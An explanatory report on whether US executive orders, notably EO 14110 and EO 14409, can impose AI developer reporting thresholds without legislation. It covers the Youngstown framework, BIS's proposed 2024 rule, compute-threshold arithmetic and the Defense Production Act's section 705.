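# Can executive orders set AI reporting thresholds without new legislation?

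## What can an executive order require of AI developers by itself?

A reporting threshold identifies the AI models that a government wants to know about. Developers whose models are above the threshold tell the government about them or let officials test them. The United States has tried this twice, in 2023 and 2026, both times by executive order because Congress has passed no statute on the subject.

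An executive order binds the officials who work for the President. It binds a private company only where a statute or the Constitution gives the President power over what that company does, and the Constitution alone gives very little such power. An order by itself can therefore require almost nothing of an AI developer, but it can require federal agencies to ask developers for information and to use the powers Congress has already given them.

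The main dates, those of the orders coming from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), are these:

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which tells the Commerce Secretary to require reports on models above a compute threshold.
- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump rescinds it.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government access to models that pass a classified test of cyber capability.
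- 29 September 2026: Trump and six AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

Only the 2023 order tried to compel anyone.

### Orders, rules and statutes

*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for Congress by an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, explains that an executive order has the force of law only if the President is using a power from Article II of the Constitution, which deals with the presidency, or a power that Congress has delegated. The Constitution does not mention executive orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but nobody seriously doubts that Presidents may. Presidents have issued written instructions to their officials since George Washington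 asked the heads of departments for "a clear account" of their affairs.

| | Executive order | Agency rule | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The President | A federal agency, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto |
| Where its force comes from | The Constitution or a statute | A statute | Congress's own constitutional powers |
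| Who can undo it | This President or a later one; a court; Congress, where it delegated the power | The agency, by a further rule; a court; Congress | Congress, by a later statute; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |

Presidents seldom impose a reporting duty themselves and instead direct an agency to do it, as Biden did in 2023. His order states that "the Secretary of Commerce shall require" companies to provide information (Federal Register, 2023). That instruction was directed at the Secretary, who had 90 days to act, so no developer owed the government a report on the day Biden signed the order. A developer would owe one only when the Secretary demanded it under a power granted by Congress, and the order could not create that power if Congress had never granted it. The closing clauses of executive orders tend to include this limit. For example, officials must carry out Executive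 Order 14409 "consistent with applicable law".

An order that addresses companies directly still faces this limit. In January 2026 Trump signed an order on defence contracting that bans dividends and share buybacks at large contractors until their performance improves. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order on Defense Contracting* (2026) pointed out that enforcement would have to stay within the statute and procurement regulations that the order cites, and that contractors might challenge the ban where their existing contracts do not allow for it. The government probably has more freedom with new contracts, because as the customer it can set terms, but it cannot use contract terms to bind a developer that sells it nothing.

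A company that objects to an executive order normally sues the responsible official. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies must act and how courts review them, does not apply directly to the President. But courts can set aside an agency's action under an order if that action conflicts with a statute, and they can bar officials from enforcing the order at all.

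### The steel seizure case

The test for presidential power comes from a dispute over steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War. Steelworkers were about to strike, so President Harry Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued the Secretary. Truman's lawyers argued that a stoppage would endanger the nation and that the President had "inherent power" to prevent one. They did not rely on any statute.

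The Supreme Court ruled against Truman within two months. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Black (1952) wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected government seizure as a way of handling strikes.

That opinion decided the case, but later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. A concurrence is an opinion by a judge who agrees with the result but gives separate reasons. Jackson wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" with what Congress has done, and he grouped the possible situations into three categories, which he admitted were somewhat over-simplified.

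Suppose an executive order requires any company that trains an AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report the size of the run and the results of its safety tests to the Commerce Department within thirty days. In the examples that follow, this reporting duty stays the same, and only what Congress has done changes.

### The imagined order in each category

Jackson's first category is action that Congress has authorised, expressly or by implication. The President's authority is then "at its maximum", because it combines the President's own powers with all those Congress can delegate, and anyone challenging the action carries a heavy burden. If Congress had passed a statute telling the President to collect reports on large training runs, an order requiring those reports would be about as safe from legal challenge as an executive order can be. It could still fail if it breached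 a constitutional right, because Congress cannot authorise such a breach.

If Congress had instead passed only a general statute about gathering information from industry, and the President cited it, the order would belong in the first category only if the statute covered it. The dispute would then be over the statute's wording. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which Richards uses to show how courts decide such disputes, the justices read the immigration statute, found that it gave the President broad discretion, and upheld restrictions on entry from certain countries. That case concerned national security and foreign affairs, where judges usually defer to the President. They may defer less on domestic matters. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers. A training-run order would involve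 both national security and domestic business, so the government would call it national defence and an unwilling developer would call it domestic business regulation.

In the second category, Congress has neither granted the power nor refused it, and the imagined order cites no statute. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the President and Congress may share authority or nobody is sure who holds it. He expected the outcome to depend more on the pressure of events than on legal theory, and he accepted that inaction by Congress can sometimes invite a President to act.

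A long practice that Congress has accepted can support a presidential order that no statute authorizes. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld presidential orders reserving public land, though no specific statute allowed them, because Congress had acquiesced in at least 252 of them. AI reporting has no comparable history. The 2023 order lasted less than fifteen months, and because Biden claimed a statutory basis for it, it is poor evidence that Congress has accepted a presidential power to demand information from developers without a statute.

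The President would also need a constitutional power to rely on, and Jackson was skeptical of the possible sources. He did not accept that the clause vesting "the executive Power" in the President grants every power an executive might want. He also did not think that command of the army and navy makes the President commander of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants". He was wary of treating necessity as a source of power, because he suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Jackson was writing about the seizure of steel mills, which is far more drastic than a reporting requirement, so a court might well be more lenient here. It would still expect the President to identify a clause that allows him to compel reports.

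In the third category, the President acts against the express or implied will of Congress, and presidential power is "at its lowest ebb". Jackson placed the steel seizure here because Congress had already legislated on how the government could take over plants or property and how it should handle strikes that threatened the economy. Truman had used none of those procedures. One of the statutes was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry for national defence, which Biden cited in his 2023 AI order. According to Black's opinion, the government said it had not used the Act's seizure provisions because they were "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

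The hypothetical order would fall into this category if Congress had voted not to require reports on training runs, or had set up its own reporting scheme with a different threshold. A President is more likely to invite the objection Truman faced by deciding that a statutory procedure for collecting information is too slow and announcing a quicker one on presidential authority alone.

Disputes do not always fit one category, and the Supreme Court said in 1981 that presidential actions lie along a spectrum from explicit congressional authorisation to explicit prohibition. For AI reporting, though, most of the dispute is about whether an order can fall in the first category, where the president acts with Congress's authorisation.

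### Two meanings of "without legislation"

As of 6 December 2026, Congress has not passed a law about AI reporting. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on the most advanced AI models, one of them still a discussion draft. A pending bill neither gives the President power nor takes any away.

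It is an open question whether a court could read an existing law to allow a threshold. The lack of an AI statute does not settle it, because Congress often writes in general terms that Presidents then apply to things its members never had in mind. In April 2020, for example, Trump found that meat and poultry met the criteria of the Defense Production Act and used it to keep meat and poultry plants running through the Covid-19 pandemic, without new legislation for that purpose.

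A reporting order can therefore be lawful even though Congress has never legislated on AI reporting. But citing a statute in the order does not prove that it is lawful, because the President can be wrong about what the statute allows.

Congress can also authorize an executive order after the president issues it. In 1923 President Warren Harding created a petroleum reserve in Alaska, and it was unclear whether he had the power to include land under water. The Supreme Court eventually held that this did not matter, because Congress had ratified his order in the act that made Alaska a state. Congress has also ratified orders through spending laws that referred to their results. A spending law might similarly ratify an AI reporting order whose legal authority is in doubt, though courts rarely infer approval from silence alone.

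A later president can revoke an order even if it rests on an old statute. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush told most federal contractors to post notices that workers need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Donald Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on the first day of his second term.

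### Where to draw the line, and what must follow

A reporting order has to identify the models it covers. One way is by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The 2023 order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models. A data centre performing 10^20 operations a second would reach that figure in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

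A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, from the number of chips and the planned length of the run, and so knows whether the reporting duty will apply. But compute is only a proxy for the danger that governments worry about, so a developer with a more efficient training method may build an equally dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

A capability threshold directly measures the abilities that cause concern. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Such tests can identify a small but dangerous model and exclude a large harmless one. But they can't be run until a model exists, so the result comes late, and it depends on how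 good the tests are.

Secrecy makes this harder because developers cannot look up a classified threshold. The June order therefore lets them ask the government whether a model is above it. Being unable to look up the threshold is a nuisance in a voluntary scheme, but it could be a legal defect in a compulsory one, because enforcing a duty without adequate notice may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process.

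A threshold determines only which developers are covered. To give the government reliable information, a reporting scheme needs four stages: a duty or request to report, the report itself, a check, and a consequence for developers who refuse or lie. Officials must check both whether the reports they receive are true and whether any developer above the threshold has failed to report. Without these checks, developers who under-report do better than honest ones, and if a failed check has no consequence, officials can do nothing about the breaches they find.

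A President can set up a fair amount of a reporting system without Congress. Officials can request and receive reports and design tests, within their agencies' budgets. But they need legal authority over a company to require it to comply, to inspect records it wants to keep closed, or to fine it. Trump's June order does none of these things. Its framework is voluntary, and a separate clause states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service noted that the government will have a gap in its coverage if a major developer declines to take part.

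## What did the 2023 order ask developers to report?

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) deals with reporting. It covers companies developing very large AI models and anyone with a very large computing cluster, which is a group of machines networked to work on one job.

### Which models and clusters counted

The order calls these models "dual-use foundation models". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and is useful in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.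 A model still meets the definition if its developer adds safeguards against these uses.

That is largely a definition by capability, and officials would have struggled to apply it by itself, since experts may disagree about what counts as a serious risk. Section 4.2(b) supplied numbers. Until the Commerce Secretary chose different ones, the reporting duty would apply to:

- any model trained using more than 10^26 operations;
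- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences, using more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

These counts include integer as well as floating-point arithmetic, so a developer could not escape them by switching from one to the other.

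The cluster threshold roughly matches the main model threshold. Training runs do not reach a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, but a cluster at the threshold running at 40 per cent of that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Such a cluster would need 100,000 chips if each performed 10^15 operations a second.

### What they had to disclose

Developers had to report on three subjects. The first was their "ongoing or planned activities" to train or develop dual-use foundation models, along with the physical and cyber security protecting that work. Because the duty covered plans and applied to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model, the government could expect to hear about a large training run before it began.

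Developers also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and how the developers were protecting them. The weights are the model's trained parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission.

Finally, developers had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, and describe what they had done to make the model safer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any testing they had conducted on:

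- making biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself.

The order required companies to share the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted," but it did not require them to run the tests. A developer that had never tested for biological weapons risks would have had no results on them to report. Section 4.2(a) also gave the Commerce Department no power to delay or forbid a model because of what a report contained.

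Owners of large clusters had to report only each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This duty applied to any individual or organisation that owned one, even a company that rented out computing power and developed no models itself.

In Section 4.2(c), Biden told the Secretary to propose regulations requiring American cloud computing companies to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. The default test was again 10^26 operations, but the training also had to use a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. For this section, Biden relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks and on a statute other than the Defense Production Act.

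### Why the numbers were interim

The order's 10^26 threshold was a default, though people often describe it as the order's definition of a dangerous model. Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Secretary to define the "technical conditions" for reporting and update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The published numbers applied only "until such technical conditions are defined".

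The Secretary could therefore change the thresholds without a new executive order or a vote in Congress. This was useful because developers were increasing their training compute quickly, and a fixed number would have covered more and more models, including ones no longer close to the most capable. The Secretary could also have lowered a threshold if smaller models turned out to be dangerous. The phrase "technical conditions" is loose enough that it might even have allowed a threshold based on test results instead of compute.

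### Just under the line, and just over it

Engineers commonly estimate the compute used to train a language model with this formula:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. Running the model forward takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those, N counts only the active parameters.

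Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That is 4 per cent below the threshold, so the developer does not have to report the model. With 42 trillion tokens, the total is 1.008 × 10^26, and the developer has to report it. The total reaches the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens. The two models would probably be very hard to tell apart in use, and a developer who preferred not to report could stop at 41 trillion tokens and lose very little.

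The formula covers only the main training run. Developers usually train a model further afterwards, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task and training favours the ones that score well. If the developer of the smaller model used another 5 × 10^24 operations for this further training, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26. The order's threshold depends on the computing power used to train the model, which most naturally means all of it, so this model would exceed the threshold.

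The order set a far lower threshold for models trained on biological data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of DNA takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which was enough to require a report. The same run on ordinary text would reach only about a thousandth of the general threshold. The DNA model has too few parameters to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, and DNA is hardly the "broad data" that the definition requires. But section 4.2(b) applied the reporting duty to "any model" above the threshold, so the developer would probably have had to report anyway.

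### The rule that BIS proposed

The Secretary gave the job to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and industry surveys. BIS first sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Such a survey reaches only companies that officials already know about. To get regular reports from everyone above the threshold, BIS proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

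Under the proposal, reporting would have worked like this:

1. Anyone who was carrying out an "applicable activity", or planned to within six months, would notify BIS by email. This meant a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring or building a large cluster. Notifications were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October.
2. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the developer had to answer within 30 calendar days.
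3. If a notification or an answer was incomplete, BIS would say so and the developer would have 14 days to resubmit it. This could happen more than once.
4. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the developer would have seven days, but could ask for longer.
5. A developer with nothing further to report would still have to confirm that every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it could stop, until it had a new activity to report.

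Suppose this rule had been in force and a company planned to start a large training run in August. The company would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, because the notification due that day covered plans up to 15 October. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due by 31 May. If BIS had found them incomplete on 10 June, the company would have had until 24 June to fix them. Officials would have had most of the information more than a month before training started.

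Officials would have had less warning of a training run planned at short notice. A company that decided on 16 April to begin training in May would not have had to tell BIS until 15 July, when the run might already be over. The proposal also set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

The initial email would have been brief, because BIS would have sought most of the information through follow-up questions, which the proposed rule did not specify. BIS would have had to ask about the three subjects in Biden's order (training, weights and red-team results) and about a fourth, which covered other information on safety and reliability, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS's explanation in the Federal Register says that section 4.2(a)(i) of the order mandates this fourth subject, but that section does not include it. The proposed rule also allowed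 BIS to ask about matters outside all four subjects, so a developer could not have learned from the rule alone how much it would have to disclose.

When it proposed the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the information vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability". The rule would have required companies to describe their safety measures, but it set no such standards. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence.

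BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It believed that developers had used fewer than 10^26 operations for "all or virtually all models in use". It put the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks' work for one person. BIS expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, but thought the Secretary's updates to the thresholds might limit the increase.

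### How the rule differed from the order

BIS kept the main number and changed a good deal around it.

| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports on models | Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models | US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the US, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches |
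| General model threshold | A model trained using more than 10^26 operations | A training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
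| Future plans | No time limit | The next six months |

The higher networking speed would have excluded some clusters from the definition, but dropping the single-site condition would have added clusters spread across several data centres with fast enough connections. Developers using such clusters could have argued that the order did not cover them. Some chips can skip calculations involving zeros, and their makers may advertise a higher maximum speed on that basis. BIS specified "without sparsity" because it wanted the lower figure.

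BIS also specified that one multiplication followed by one addition, the basic step in training a neural network, was to count as two operations. The formula above counts the same way, which is how it arrives at 6. A developer who counted the pair as one operation would have calculated about 5 × 10^25 operations for the run on 42 trillion tokens, half the correct figure and well below the threshold.

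Other changes created new uncertainty. The order's threshold depends on the compute used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule's depends on the compute used in a "training run", which BIS defined as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". BIS included both initial training and later fine-tuning, but did not say whether to add them together. A developer who used 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning might have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold. BIS presumably did not intend that, and could have stated in a final rule that all the training of one model counts as one run.

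BIS wrote that it intended the requirements for dual-use foundation models, but the operative text applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold. A company training a weather-forecasting model above the threshold would have had to notify BIS even if the model posed no security risk. This made the rule broader than its stated purpose, which was arguably sensible because companies could not decide for themselves whether their models were dangerous.

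### What the public was asked

BIS gave the public 30 days to comment, until 11 October 2024. It particularly wanted to know whether developers should notify it quarterly, how it should collect and store such sensitive information, and whether the thresholds were right.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to using computing thresholds at all in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024). The objection applied to the order as much as to the rule, because BIS had taken the 10^26 figure directly from Biden's order, but BIS had the power to choose another measure as the Secretary's delegate. An agency normally responds to the main comments when it publishes a final rule, and BIS never published one.

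### What the rescission did

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which listed it among 78 revoked executive actions on subjects from climate change to voting. The list gave no separate reason for revoking Biden's order.

The revocation ended the instruction to the Commerce Secretary to require reports, along with the default thresholds, but it did not repeal any statute. BIS had also cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order that delegates powers under it. Trump left both in place, so BIS kept whatever power it already had to survey industry. The emergency behind the cloud provisions also remained in effect, as Trump told Congress in March in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

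The revocation did not withdraw the proposed rule either. Trump told two of his policy advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". Three days later he signed another order, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which called for an immediate review of all regulations and other actions taken under Biden's AI order. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* notes that this order instructed advisers to identify any that might conflict with the new administration's policy. Neither order mentioned the BIS proposal by name.

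This made little difference to developers. Because a proposed rule is not binding, they had never had to send quarterly notifications, and now there was no prospect that they would.

The proposed rule, however, stayed on the federal regulatory agenda after the order was rescinded. Agencies publish this list of the rules they are working on twice a year, and the spring 2025 edition was the Trump administration's first, according to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) showed that in September, almost eight months after the rescission, the agenda still listed the AI reporting rule at the "Final Rule Stage". Probably nobody had removed the entry, as it is hard to believe that anyone at BIS was about to finish the rule.

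There is less evidence from 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the Commerce Department's agenda, does not include the AI reporting rule among the seven rulemakings it lists as withdrawn or among the pending rules. This omission proves little, because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 financial year shows more about what officials wanted. BIS's most important planned actions were a replacement for Biden's export rule on AI chips, a process for copper tariffs, and looser export controls on drones.

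As of 6 December 2026, BIS appears to have published neither a final rule nor a notice withdrawing the proposal. The proposal is dead in practice, though perhaps not formally. An administration that wanted these reports would probably have to propose a rule again, because the 2024 text cites a revoked order as part of its authority and relies on an estimate of the industry more than two years old.

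## Does the Defense Production Act authorise such reports?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) probably allows the government to survey AI developers about their computing capacity, training plans and security. It gives weaker support for the permanent reports on safety that Biden and BIS also wanted. The power expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it again.

### What the President can demand

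The power comes from section 705 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It applies to "any person", including companies, and lets the President:

- obtain information and require reports;
- require people to keep records;
- inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property";
- take sworn testimony.

The President may do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation can impose the same duty on every company above a threshold, whereas a subpoena is a demand to a particular person. The words "or otherwise" leave room for other methods, such as the survey that BIS sent to AI developers in January 2024.

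Section 705 does not mention AI or contain a threshold. A President who used it for AI reporting would have to choose the threshold, and could base it on compute or capability.

BIS's 2024 proposal relied on written questions and answers, but section 705 authorises much more than that. If a developer reported a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and officials doubted the figure, they could require the developer to keep its training logs. They could also inspect the logs, visit the data centre and question an engineer under oath. The Constitution's limits on searches would still apply to the visit. The developer could send certified copies of its records instead of taking the originals to Washington, and an engineer who received a subpoena could bring a lawyer.

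Section 705 does not let the government license a model or delay its release. It probably does not let officials order new safety tests either, because the power to obtain information does not obviously include the power to make a company do research. Biden's order avoided this problem by requiring only the results of tests that developers had already run.

### What happens on refusal

If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further disobedience as contempt. Section 706 lets the government seek a court order to enforce duties imposed in other ways. The Attorney General controls all litigation under the Act, so BIS could not take a developer to court without the Justice Department.

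Wilful refusal is also a crime under section 705, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine was $1,000 until Congress raised it in 1992. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but the possibility of prison might concern the executive responsible for the answers.

A developer that miscounted its operations and so sent no report would have broken a rule like the one BIS proposed. But because of the word "willfully", prosecutors would struggle to convict it of a crime unless they could show that it knew a report was due.

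### Purposes and preconditions

Section 705 lets the President demand information only if it is "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act, or the regulations and orders made under it. The President judges this "in his discretion", so a court would be reluctant to second-guess the decision, but the demand still needs some connection with the Act.

In 2003 Congress added a sentence to the Act confirming that the President may collect information for "industry studies" that assess whether the US industrial base can support the national defence. BIS relies on this sentence when it surveys an industry, and the legal case for AI reporting depends heavily on it.

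The President must also issue regulations ensuring that officials meet two conditions before they use the power:

1. A "competent authority" has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry.
2. No federal or "other responsible agency" already has adequate and authoritative data.

BIS's 2024 proposal does not clearly meet the requirement to define the scope, because it would have let BIS ask about matters outside the four subjects it named. BIS could perhaps have fixed this by defining the scope of each list of questions before sending it.

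The condition about existing data matters more now than it did in 2024. If a developer has let the National Security Agency test a model under Trump's voluntary framework, BIS should find out what the agency learned before demanding the same facts. The developer could object to a duplicate request. BIS might answer that the agency's results were inadequate because they were classified or covered only cyber skills.

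These conditions are modest compared with those elsewhere in the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that before a President can use the Act to control the distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. Section 705 requires neither these findings nor a declared emergency.

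### How secret the answers would be

Developers can get the Act's protection against publication by asking for it. An official who wilfully breaches that protection faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to answer.

The law is less clear on whether BIS could pass a developer's answers to another agency. Section 705 forbids officials to publish or disclose them, which might cover sharing within the government. But in 1953 Congress added a special rule for information held by the Office of Price Stabilization, which had run price controls. That rule, repealed in 1992, expressly barred disclosure "to the public or to another Federal agency". The general rule doesn't mention other agencies, so the government could argue that BIS may share red-team results with the National Security Agency. A developer worried about trade secrets would want BIS to settle this in its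 regulations.

### From the President to BIS

The Act gives these powers to the President, who has delegated most of them, mainly through Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in March 2012. The order divides responsibility by type of resource. For example, the Agriculture Secretary is responsible for food and the Energy Secretary for energy. The Commerce Secretary is responsible for all materials, services and facilities that the order does not assign to another department. AI models and the computers that train them fit most naturally into this category.

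The order also lets each agency head use the Act's general provisions, including section 705, when carrying out the powers delegated to that agency. BIS acts for the Commerce Secretary, and in 2024 it proposed adding the AI reporting rule to its existing regulations on industrial base surveys.

This arrangement lets the President change who collects the information without asking Congress. Trump has amended the 2012 delegations twice this year. The second amendment, in September, allowed the Interior and Energy Departments to use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), a report by the news site Fingerlakes1.com. He could likewise move AI reporting from Commerce to another department. But delegating a power does not enlarge it, so no department could use section 705 to ask a question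 that the section does not authorise.

### The case for using the Act

The Biden administration believed the Act covered AI reporting, and BIS explained why when it proposed its rule. Manufacturers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI models, so the defence industry increasingly depended on the companies developing them. BIS wanted to know how many companies could build the largest models and whether the government needed to encourage more development. It treated safety and reliability as part of the same inquiry because the armed forces cannot depend on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate.

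The Act's definition of "national defense" helps this argument. It covers weapons, but also homeland security, energy production, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity". A model that can find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software is clearly relevant to critical infrastructure, even if its developer sells nothing to the Pentagon.

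Congress itself made the definition of "national defense" this broad, and the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* lists the broadening among the changes Congress has made. The 2003 law that added the sentence on industry studies also added the protection of critical infrastructure to the definition. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that Congress wanted officials to study industries that matter to infrastructure as well as those that make military equipment.

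Industry surveys are also routine. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to learn what was holding back 3D printing in the defence industry, according to a notice on Newsroom America. If BIS can ask manufacturers about 3D printing because the military needs it, it can probably also ask AI developers about computing clusters. Some of these developers are defence suppliers. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

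A developer with no military customers would still be part of the industry. The government might need its products in a crisis, and section 705 applies to any person, not just to contractors.

### The case against

Critics reply that the Act is about production. It mainly lets the President put government orders ahead of private ones and expand supply through loans, purchases and subsidies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accused Biden of turning a law meant to encourage production into a way to regulate AI.

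The wording of section 705 gives this objection some support. The information has to help in administering the Act, so it is fair to ask which of the Act's powers the reports would serve. A list of computing clusters would help an official find capacity for an urgent military project. It is much harder to see how officials would use the Act's powers over contracts and finance to respond to a report that a chatbot had given bad advice about pathogens. They would be more likely to regulate the developer by pressing it to change the model.

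Permanent reporting also looks different from a study. The 3D printing survey has a defined group of respondents and a problem to investigate, and its purpose is to help industry produce more. BIS's quarterly reports would have had no end date. BIS further damaged its case by tying the reports to standards of safety and reliability, which a challenger would cite as evidence that it was supervising the industry rather than studying it.

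The Act's critics also object to how Presidents of both parties have used it. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention that rests on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Grabow objects to subsidies for favoured industries, not to AI reports. This objection supports amending the Act more than reading it narrowly, because judges have to apply the broad definition that Congress enacted.

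A challenger could also argue that Congress would not have authorised a scheme for supervising AI through a 1950 statute about mobilisation. This is a version of the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

### Testing both arguments against the text

Neither side's argument fits the whole of section 705. Critics are right that the demand must serve the Act, but section 705 allows more than occasional studies. The President may "require such reports and the keeping of such records" by regulation, and regulations normally impose continuing duties. Under the 2003 sentence, the power "includes" industry studies, which implies that other uses are permitted.

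The government's argument, by contrast, reads the Act too broadly. Even under a broad definition of national defence, not every fact about an AI model is relevant to administering the Act. If BIS can demand information about anything that might affect homeland security, requiring a connection with the Act barely limits what it can demand. The fairest test is to consider separately each item that Biden and BIS requested.

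| Information | Connection with the Act | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Location and capacity of large clusters | How much computing power industry could supply in an emergency | Very good |
| Planned training runs | What developers will soon be able to supply | Good |
| Who holds a model's weights, and how they protect them | Whether an enemy could steal or sabotage a model that the military uses | Good |
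| Red-team results on cyberattacks | Protection of critical infrastructure, and whether the military can rely on the model | Fairly good |
| Red-team results on biological weapons | Homeland security, but little to do with what industry can supply | Doubtful |
| Other safety measures for commercial models | Relevant mainly if the military might use the model | Doubtful |

The doubtful items are the ones that people worried about AI safety most want reported. BIS could strengthen its case for requiring them by tying them to a decision under the Act. For example, if the Pentagon were considering buying a model for military laboratories, BIS could ask how the model responds to requests for help with a pathogen. The possible purchase would probably justify asking a few likely suppliers, but not every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

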